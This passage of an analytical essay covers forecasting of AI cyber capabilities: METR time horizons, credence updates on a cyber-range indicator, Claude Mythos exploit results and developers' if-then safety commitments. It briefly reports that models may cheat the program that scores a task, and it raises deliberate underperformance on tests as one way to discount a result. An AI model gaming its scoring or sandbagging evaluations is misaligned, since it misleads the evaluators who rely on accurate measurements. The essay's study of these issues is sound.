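Measurements of a model's ability also depend on how evaluators score cheating, since a model may trick the program that scores a task instead of doing the task. Suppose that in ten runs of a long task a model succeeds honestly four times, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if evaluators leave those runs out. Its 50% time horizon could therefore be shorter or longer than this task, depending on how cheating is scored. In June 2026 METR obtained three incompatible figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by scoring cheating in different ways, and it didn't consider them robust. For someone judging attacks, it isn't obvious that cheating should count as failure, since attackers also look for ways in that nobody intended.

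Even a lower bound on a model's horizon can be informative. On 8 May, METR added a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If Cotra had used this only to rule out lower values, her original median of 24 hours would have risen to about 29. By that date, the 212-day trend predicted a horizon of only about 8 hours and the 89-day trend about 17, so the bound is good evidence against the 212-day trend, although it can't show whether growth was even faster than the 89-day trend. METR's own doubts about measurements in this range weaken the evidence somewhat.

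Treating a lower bound as an ordinary measurement can hide progress. If three models in a row score "at least 16 hours", the chart looks flat even if each model is much better than the last.

Forecasting is still difficult with METR's newer results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

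Even when time horizons are measured accurately, equal proportional increases in them may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the easier jump between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so a trend fitted to that period may overstate how fast their underlying ability was growing.

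In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the people it timed were a small, biased sample. He also points out that none of the tasks involved competing with another agent. This is particularly relevant to attacks, because it means a model's time horizon is little evidence of how the model would cope with defenders who respond.

### Measuring the pace inside AI companies

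In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, including unreleased ones. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

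Some forecasters changed their views sharply. *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who moved his median date for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. It also reports that his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given such a fast acceleration only about a 4% chance. The essay suggests that much of the evidence behind these changes was available months earlier, but also that some people may now be overreacting.

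Outsiders can't check the finding properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that its index covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

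The published scores also fit more than one forecast. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted them and found that they fit a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. On that fit, Anthropic's models would gain about 25 points in the next year. METR's line has no jump and rises by 29 points a year, about 1.9 times the old rate. If there had been only a jump, with growth continuing at the old rate, the models would gain about 15 points, but METR's data on unreleased models are evidence against that.

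OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. In both months, success was 10 or 11 percentage points lower on the tasks that were twice as long, so a rise of 22 or 23 points is roughly what one would expect if the time horizon had doubled twice in seven months, or once every three and a half months. This assumes that researchers gave the agents similar kinds of work in both months.

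Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same company's data. He calculates that the longest tasks agents can complete with 80% reliability take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

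Both readings could be right, because agents may be getting better at long tasks, which they still often fail, without becoming reliable on short ones. Which reading matters more depends on the attack. A criminal who tries the same attack on a thousand companies can tolerate a low success rate, but an attacker who has only one target and loses access after a noticeable mistake needs a high one.

### The case for a slowdown

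There are good reasons to expect growth to slow. Developers can't keep increasing their spending on computing power this quickly forever. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, at least at Anthropic. Some of the gains may also be hard to repeat. Companies recently moved a large share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that share can't rise much further once it is most of the total.

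Redwood Research points out that models still have poor judgement in many fields, and that their judgement is improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks. As routine work becomes easy, poor judgement may increasingly limit what they can do. Governments or companies may also deliberately slow development.

The past trend can't rule out a slowdown. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, but a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, looks almost the same at first. The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. If the ceiling were 120 hours, a model at 12 hours would be 10% below the exponential, which is too little to notice when the measurement's uncertainty range runs from 5 to 66 hours.

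Forecasts of a slowdown in 2026 have done badly so far. Redwood Research expected progress to be a bit slower than in 2025 but later reversed that forecast. METR's researchers saw no major obstacle at Anthropic that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though they had little confidence in this because their understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. A slowdown by mid-2027 therefore seems less likely than continued growth, but a slowdown by the end of 2028 is much harder to rule out.

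To tell the two apart, the researcher needs a measure on which they predict clearly different results. METR's present tasks don't measure horizons precisely enough. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, while the gap between a horizon that doubles every four months and one that doubles every eight grows by only one doubling every eight months. At that level of precision, the two would take almost two and a half years to separate clearly.

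OpenAI's success rates could show sooner whether growth has slowed. If the horizon doubles only once between October 2026 and May 2027, agents should complete about 46% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, the same rate as in October on tasks half as long. If it again doubles twice, they should complete about 57%. A figure near 46% would suggest that growth had slowed by half, provided OpenAI hadn't changed its method or the kinds of task it counts.

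### Back to the range test

The doubling time has little effect on the researcher's 50%. By AISI's estimate, downloadable models trail the leaders by four to six months, so a downloadable model will pass the range test by 30 June 2027 only if the best hosted models could have passed it by some date between about the end of December 2026 and the end of February 2027. That is one to three months after the Zero Energy result. In that time, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, and one that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

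The researcher's estimate depends much more on how much harder the test becomes when defenders respond, and on how far the Astra models already exceed what Zero Energy required. Their perfect scores give only a lower bound on that margin. To raise her estimate to 80%, she would have to believe that hosted models can already beat active defenders, or very nearly can. She has no evidence of that, so she keeps it at 50%.

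The trend matters far more for her other figures. Her judgement runs to the end of 2028, about two years after the Zero Energy result. In that time, a horizon that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold, and one that doubles every eight months only eightfold. If she becomes convinced that growth is slowing, she should reconsider the 6% and the 2% before she changes the 50%.

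## Revising the judgement when the result arrives

Suppose that in May 2027 an evaluator publishes a test close to the one the researcher has been waiting for. The evaluator built a multi-stage cyber range, staffed it with defenders who respond during the attack, and ran one model on it 20 times. The model reached its goal in eight runs (40%). Its developer hosts the model and offers it only to approved customers.

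Her indicator requires a model with downloadable weights to succeed in at least half of ten or more runs. Nobody has tested a downloadable model, so the 40% result can't show whether the indicator has been met. Someone who is worried about AI would therefore be wrong to say that 40% is close enough, even though a model with a true success rate of 50% would complete eight or fewer of 20 runs about a quarter of the time. A sceptic would also be wrong to say that the model failed.

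### Applying the condition as written

She should start by comparing the result with her wording, before interpreting it. The model succeeded in fewer than half of its runs and its weights aren't downloadable, so the answer isn't "yes". The result doesn't make it "no" either, because the test she had described was for downloadable models, though a sceptic could point out that she had defined "no" as an evaluator running the test without any model passing. Unless an evaluator tests a downloadable model by 30 June, the answer is "untested". Her colleague settles borderline cases, and with a credence of 20% he might have preferred a "yes". If he accepts "untested" too, she probably isn't bending her own rule.

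Next she applies the update she stated in advance. "Untested" leaves her credence at 4%, and she writes that figure down even if she already thinks it is wrong.

Only then does she ask whether she has a reason to depart from it. The result does tell her something. Hosted models are ahead of downloadable ones, so if a leading hosted model succeeds in only 40% of runs, a downloadable one probably couldn't pass yet. Suppose she thinks this result is twice as probable if downloadable models lack the ability to run long intrusions against active defenders as if they have it. The probability that they have it falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and her network gives a new credence in the attack:

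1/3 × 7% + 2/3 × 1% = 3%

There is also an argument for a higher figure. Downloadable models trail the leaders by four to six months, and her judgement runs to the end of 2028. Criminals could therefore have a model as good as this one by the end of 2027, which makes the 1% look too low. If she raises it to 2%, she gets 3.7%. Her record might read:

> As of 14 May 2027, the condition has not been tested. The stated credence is 4%, but I hold 3.7%. My reason is that a hosted model managed only 40%, but downloadable models should match it this year. I will withdraw this reason if a downloadable model passes by 30 June.

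Recording the two figures separately takes one extra line. After a few dozen judgements, she can check whether her planned credences or her revised ones were more accurate. If she had recorded only the 3.7%, she couldn't tell how much of it came from the plan and how much from her later revision.

### A clause for partial results

She could have avoided most of this argument by adding a clause for partial results when she wrote the indicator. The version below splits her original "no" and "untested" into five cases.

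| Result by 30 June 2027 | Probability | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model succeeds in at least half of runs | 30% | 6% |
| Downloadable model succeeds in 25% to 49% | 10% | 3% |
| Downloadable model succeeds in under 25% | 20% | 1.5% |
| Only a hosted model takes the test and succeeds in at least half | 10% | 5% |
| Only a hosted model takes the test and succeeds in under half | 10% | 3% |
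| Nobody runs the test | 20% | 4% |

The clause is consistent with her earlier plan. The two rows that replace "no" still average 2%, the three that replace "untested" still average 4%, and the whole table averages 4%. If no downloadable model is tested by the deadline, she moves to 3% based on the result from May.

The argument that downloadable models will soon catch up would still matter, but she would have weighed it when she chose the 3%, without knowing which way it would push her. In May 2027 she does know, so she could easily give it more or less weight than it deserves.

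She can't write a row for every possibility, and each new row needs more invented numbers. The awkward cases worth covering are the fairly likely ones, such as a partial score, the wrong kind of model or a late report. For example, if an evaluator runs the test in June and publishes in July, her wording makes the result "untested" because it requires a report by 30 June.

### Blaming another assumption

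Clear wording makes it possible to tell whether a prediction failed, but not why. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists can never test a hypothesis by itself, because to get a prediction from it they also have to assume that their instruments work, that nothing has disturbed the experiment, and much else. When the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem.

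Whatever result an AI model gets on a test, people who expected a different one can find reasons to discount it, and sometimes those reasons are correct. If a model fails a cyber range, they can blame poor tools, too small a budget or deliberate underperformance by the model, and if it passes, they can blame an unrealistic network or a leaked solution.

The probabilities someone assigns to their assumptions limit how far they can attribute a failed test to another assumption being wrong. Suppose the researcher's colleague is 80% sure that a downloadable model can beat active defenders, and 90% sure that the evaluators will get its best performance out of it. If these are independent and the model passes only if both are true, he gives failure a probability of 28%, made up of 20% that the model lacks the ability and 8% that it has the ability but the evaluators don't get its best performance.

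If the model fails, his credence that it has the ability should fall from 80% to 8/28, or 29%, and his confidence in the evaluators should fall from 90% to 64%. He can put some of the blame on the evaluators, but not enough to keep his original view. To stay even 70% sure of the model's ability, he would have had to be only about 42% confident in the evaluators before the test. This is a good reason to write down one's confidence in a test as well as the expected result.

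### When a correction is more than an excuse

When predictions failed, astronomers have sometimes blamed an assumption other than the theory, with both good and bad results. In the nineteenth century Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be and found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also deviated, Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped to predict Neptune, proposed another unseen planet. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit.

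The philosopher Imre Lakatos drew a general standard from such cases in 1970. Scientists may protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, but each change should predict something new, and at least some of those predictions should come true. He called a series of changes progressive if it meets this standard, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures after they happen.

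Sceptics could cite the configuration error that gave models a head start in AISI's Zero Energy test, and this correction could meet the standard. A sceptic who thinks the error explains the result should expect the Astra models to do clearly worse on a repaired range, and should give up the correction if they still complete every run. Analysts partly blamed the poor results of Active Site's trial on bad advice from the models. That explanation could also be proved wrong, because it implies that novices should do better with newer models that give better advice.

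A correction should also apply to results that suit the person making it. Someone who dismisses a failure because ten runs are too few must also dismiss a pass in ten runs, since luck can push a score either way. Some objections, though, weaken a pass more than a failure. Zero Energy had no security staff, which made it easier, so a sceptic can reasonably discount a pass on it while treating a failure as strong evidence.

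### Nicholas Carlini's change of mind

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives an unusually frank account of being wrong. Between about 2018 and 2021, he thought that language models were "fun toys to play around with" and had no practical use. He thought this because he expected that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and he was fairly sure that it would never build an internal model of the world.

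Models then became far more capable than he had thought possible, and he came to rely on them in his work. He wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind," when he could have argued that they were still only predicting words, or drawn a new line slightly beyond what they could do. But he was slow to change it, keeping his old view through the releases of GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM, which he now regards as groundbreaking.

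He went from being certain to being unsure. He wrote that within three to five years models might outperform human experts at most economically useful thinking, or might improve only in ordinary ways. He still suspects that something fundamental will stop their growth, but admits that he has no evidence for this and doesn't know what it would be.

Carlini asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to commit to a specific line and to change their minds if a model crosses it. He suggests several, such as learning a new board game from its rules or producing work better than any example in the training data, and notes that models have already partly crossed most of them. He also says he would doubt rapid growth if, within a year or two, nobody had shown how to train a new generation of models on the outputs of the current one. This was a weak test, because he thought DeepSeek's r1 model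 had already shown almost exactly that.

He asked for more precise commitments in earlier essays. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that many people hold very confident opinions about AI although they would have been just as confident, and wrong, five years before. He asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give a range with a 90% chance of containing each answer. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, judges that the readers were probably overconfident, although it was too early to grade them. He could judge this before the answers were known because two ranges that don't overlap can't both be right.

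Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes a similar change in *On being wrong about AI*. He writes that he "updated, hard" once he saw the evidence, and did not invent reasons why it didn't count. He then took a job at OpenAI, and Carlini announced in his essay that he was about to join Anthropic. Both have therefore had a financial interest in AI since changing their minds, which is a reason to check their later claims but not to doubt that they were wrong before.

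### Arvind Narayanan's conditions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that AI will change the world gradually because organisations take a long time to adopt it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, he and Ajeya Cotra agreed on several results that would count against his view. Cotra asked what he would think if a fairly general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He replied that this "would significantly change my evaluation", even if the technology succeeded in only one application.

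This was a real commitment, but a loose one. He didn't say how far his view would move, and only he can judge the result, because the test is partly whether he would want the assistant. A tighter test would be whether, by 31 December 2026, he regularly lets a single assistant book travel and answer email without checking each step.

Narayanan's later writing seems at first to withdraw the commitment. He and Sayash Kapoor wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* after disappointment with GPT-5 had moved some readers towards their view. They told these readers that a disappointing model was no reason to agree, and that a breakthrough "shouldn't cause you to be more skeptical of our views". Their thesis is that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities grow quickly.

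The two positions are compatible because Narayanan's condition was about a product that ordinary people trust with their money, not a laboratory breakthrough. He and Kapoor also applied their rule to a result that favoured them, which people who change their criteria after the fact rarely do.

But they also describe the core of their thesis as "almost tautological", and no evidence could count against a tautology. They do make some riskier predictions, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. According to FRI, the best models were approaching superforecasters' accuracy in 2026, which is some evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it. In the interview with Cotra, Narayanan proposed judging whole worldviews by how well many such predictions turn out, rather than by single yes-or-no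 questions. Lakatos also judged a theory by its record over time, but that works only if people write down the predictions and don't drop the ones that fail.

In May 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916. Writing in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they found that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google hadn't released the code, but they accepted that evidence was mounting of agents working almost unaided for very long periods on certain tasks. That evidence doesn't meet the condition about the assistant because, as Narayanan had stressed in the interview, an agent can easily retry a failed programming step, whereas a wrong flight booking costs money.

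He gave Cotra another condition that is more relevant to attacks. If the balance in cybersecurity shifted towards attackers as models improved, he would accept that some level of AI ability is too dangerous to develop without precautions. He saw no evidence of such a shift at the time and thought cybersecurity was "in a pretty good place". He wanted someone to measure the balance by setting automated attackers against automated defenders, as the US defence research agency DARPA did in a competition that ended in 2016.

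A year later he and Kapoor wrote that AI might upset the balance and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. The National Academies also expect attackers to benefit first. These are opinions and forecasts, not the measurement he asked for, so his condition remains unmet. He also didn't specify how long the shift would have to last, which is the main question about Claude Mythos.

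### Sayash Kapoor's argument from older tools

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it first to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software. Six weeks later Kapoor and Narayanan put the abilities of language models into historical context in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They discuss Glasswing and the question Mythos raised of whether governments should restrict what AI companies can release, though they don't name Mythos.

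For years, fuzzers (programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes) have found weaknesses on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, so defenders had the same tools as attackers, plus better access to the systems they were testing, and fuzzers became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why a better method should need extraordinary measures if society has already absorbed this one. They would prefer governments to pay for stronger defences, especially for organisations that can't afford them.

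Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 weaknesses in its Firefox browser and has fixed them. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the engineer Niels Provos used older models, some of them downloadable, to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. Mythos may therefore be a smaller advance in finding bugs than it seemed.

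The best reply is that finding a bug is only part of an attack, and Mythos improved most at the next step, turning the bug into a working exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox weaknesses into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times with the same set. Mythos also took complete control of ten fully patched programs from a collection that fuzzers routinely test, which neither of two earlier Claude models did for any program. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

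A criminal with a fuzzer got a list of crashes but still needed an expert to make use of them. That gave defenders time and kept most criminals out. If a model removes the need for an expert, the history of fuzzers is a poor guide to what happens next. Provos's result doesn't answer this objection, because he is an expert himself and the result concerns finding bugs.

The reply has its own weaknesses. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it couldn't publish the details of most of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found for others to check, because over 99% were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues themselves draw the comparison with fuzzers, and they expect defenders to benefit more in the end, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". Kapoor and Narayanan likewise concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers could briefly bring down major websites.

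So the disagreement is largely about how long the bad period lasts and whether restrictions would shorten it. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, think there may be "a few years of constant hacks", because older systems such as those in banking won't get patches quickly enough. Kapoor and Narayanan don't say how long the brief period they describe could last this time. Without an end date, their argument fits either result, because a rise in attacks can be read as a temporary setback and no rise as proof of good defences.

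Those who don't think Mythos is a break with the past could make their view testable by predicting, for example, that damage from newly discovered weaknesses will peak before the end of 2028. Those who think it is a break could predict that the damage will still be rising then. Each side would have to accept the result even if it could think of a reason why that year was unusual.

### If-then commitments

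Governments and companies also write conditions in advance, usually about what they will do rather than what they will believe. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the tripwires described earlier, explained these if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They take the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays the model's release or development if the safeguards aren't ready.

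In his main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this ability may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined person from getting such advice. The developer must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Without both safeguards, the developer shouldn't even keep the model.

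Karnofsky thought such commitments would appeal to people who disagreed about AI. Someone who expected the ability soon would expect the safeguards soon, while someone who thought it would never arrive would expect to pay only for some testing. Developers could also plan ahead, for instance by hiring security staff before a model needed them. By mid-2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had promised to write similar ones.

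The hard part is finding out whether the "if" is true. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to make a real weapon with the model's help, so developers rely mostly on easier tests. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards begin when tests show that a model is near the threshold, before it is clearly past it.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Developers soon had models in that buffer. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards, stricter protections meant mainly for models that could help people make weapons, to Claude Opus 4. It said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent the "High" rating for biological risk on similar grounds.

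Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. When it announces new safeguards, outsiders learn only that its estimate is at least 10%. An outsider who had already assumed the estimate was about 15% learns almost nothing about the model. Developers would tell outsiders more by publishing their estimate along with the classification.

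*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reproduces the definitions of OpenAI's cyber ratings from the company's April 2025 framework. A model rated High removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model rated Critical can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

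In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it announced that the model had reached that level. The company had moved from taking a precaution to making a claim about what its model could do. It began the rollout two days later and limited full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

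Under OpenAI's original framework, as Karnofsky described it for the Carnegie Endowment, the company could not develop a model further if it still rated the model Critical after safeguards. Releasing Astra doesn't necessarily break that rule, since the rule depended on the rating after safeguards and OpenAI had since rewritten the framework. But people who had expected Critical to mean "stop" saw a restricted release instead. Outsiders could more easily judge whether the release was consistent with the framework if OpenAI published its ratings of the model with and without safeguards.

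Thresholds are hard to compare across companies. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much extra harm a model is likely to cause, not on what it can do, so a model could be rated High by OpenAI without reaching Google's threshold. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't check the results. METR found in 2025 that nine of twelve published policies included capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

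### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause training or release if it couldn't provide the required safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy centres on plans for improving safety and regular risk reports, and no longer specifies in advance the tests that decide whether a model is too dangerous.

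The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version described the ability of concern, roughly automating sophisticated and destructive attacks, but said that neither the exact threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet. Version 3.0 removed the category. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability, but no test result commits it to a particular response.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that safety is "a collective action problem", because the total risk depends on several developers. If one careful company stops while others continue, it may lose its influence without making anyone safer. Naming tests years ahead also has a practical drawback, because models can saturate them. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview had mostly saturated their cyber benchmarks.

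Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Some critics in AI safety go further and conclude that if-then commitments have failed, because no reliable tests show when the conditions are met and companies abandon the promised response once it becomes expensive. They would prefer rules that slow AI development immediately. Defenders answer that governments have shown even less interest in an immediate slowdown, so the failure of if-then commitments doesn't favour such rules.

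Anthropic's case partly meets Lakatos's standard. The original pledge depended on the assumption that other developers would adopt similar limits. If that assumption was false, changing the policy could be a justified correction. The new reasoning also implies that Anthropic should still be willing to pause when it is well ahead, which outsiders could test. But "a significant lead" is as vague as "significant uplift". Unless the company defines it beforehand, for example as six months on a named index, it can always decide that its lead is too small.

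The case for dropping named tests is weaker. A company that doesn't name a test can still commit to a rule for choosing one. It could promise to have an independent evaluator choose the hardest range on which the previous generation of models failed most runs. This would avoid saturated tests and stop the company from picking an easy one after seeing the scores.

None of this shows that Anthropic became less worried. A company could drop its promise to pause while believing that the danger had grown, if it thought a pause by itself would achieve nothing. Someone who lowers her credence in AI-enabled attacks because a developer relaxed its policy is wrongly treating that decision as evidence about the danger.

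### Signs that a revision has gone wrong

Some mistakes make people too worried and some make them too calm, but most can do either:

- **Rounding.** Someone treats 40% as "basically half", or treats a test that nobody ran as a failure.
- **An objection that appears only after the result.** If she trusted the evaluators in April and calls them incompetent in May, she should check what she wrote about them in April.
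- **A new line just beyond the old one.** This is reasonable once or twice. Someone who has moved it after every new model should accept, as Carlini did, that he doesn't know where the limit is.
- **"I expected that."** People say this to avoid changing their minds after a pass. If her record gives a pass only a 50% chance, she didn't expect it.
- **A leap from one extreme to the other.** A person who was 1% sure and is now 90% sure needs either overwhelming evidence or an admission that the 1% was careless.
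- **A new credence with old forecasts attached.** If a result convinces her that models are improving faster, her forecasts for the next few indicators should change as well. Cotra did this properly when she replaced her forecast for the end of 2026 after one model beat her expectations.
- **Updating twice on the same news.** This is probably the easiest mistake to make, because one result can reach people several times.

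OpenAI's warning about Astra in August 2026, its Critical rating in September and AISI's Zero Energy result in December show how this happens. All three announcements were largely about the hacking ability of closely related models. The December result added some evidence because it came from an independent body and tested a harder network. But someone who was already nearly sure in September that Astra could take over a hardened network should have changed their judgement very little.

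The researcher can also mistakenly count a result twice, once before it arrives and again afterwards. Suppose that in spring 2027 she hears that downloadable models are improving quickly, and raises the chance of a pass from 50% to 80%. Her credence in the attack rises to 5.2%. When a model passes in June, she should move to the 6% in her table. If she instead multiplies her new odds by the likelihood ratio of 1.5 that she worked out when a pass had a 50% chance, she gets almost 8%, because the 5.2% already includes part of the effect of the good performance.

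The same mistake can make someone too calm. If she lowers her credence in spring because she hears that downloadable models are struggling, and still applies the full reduction when one fails in June, she will end up below the 2% she had planned.
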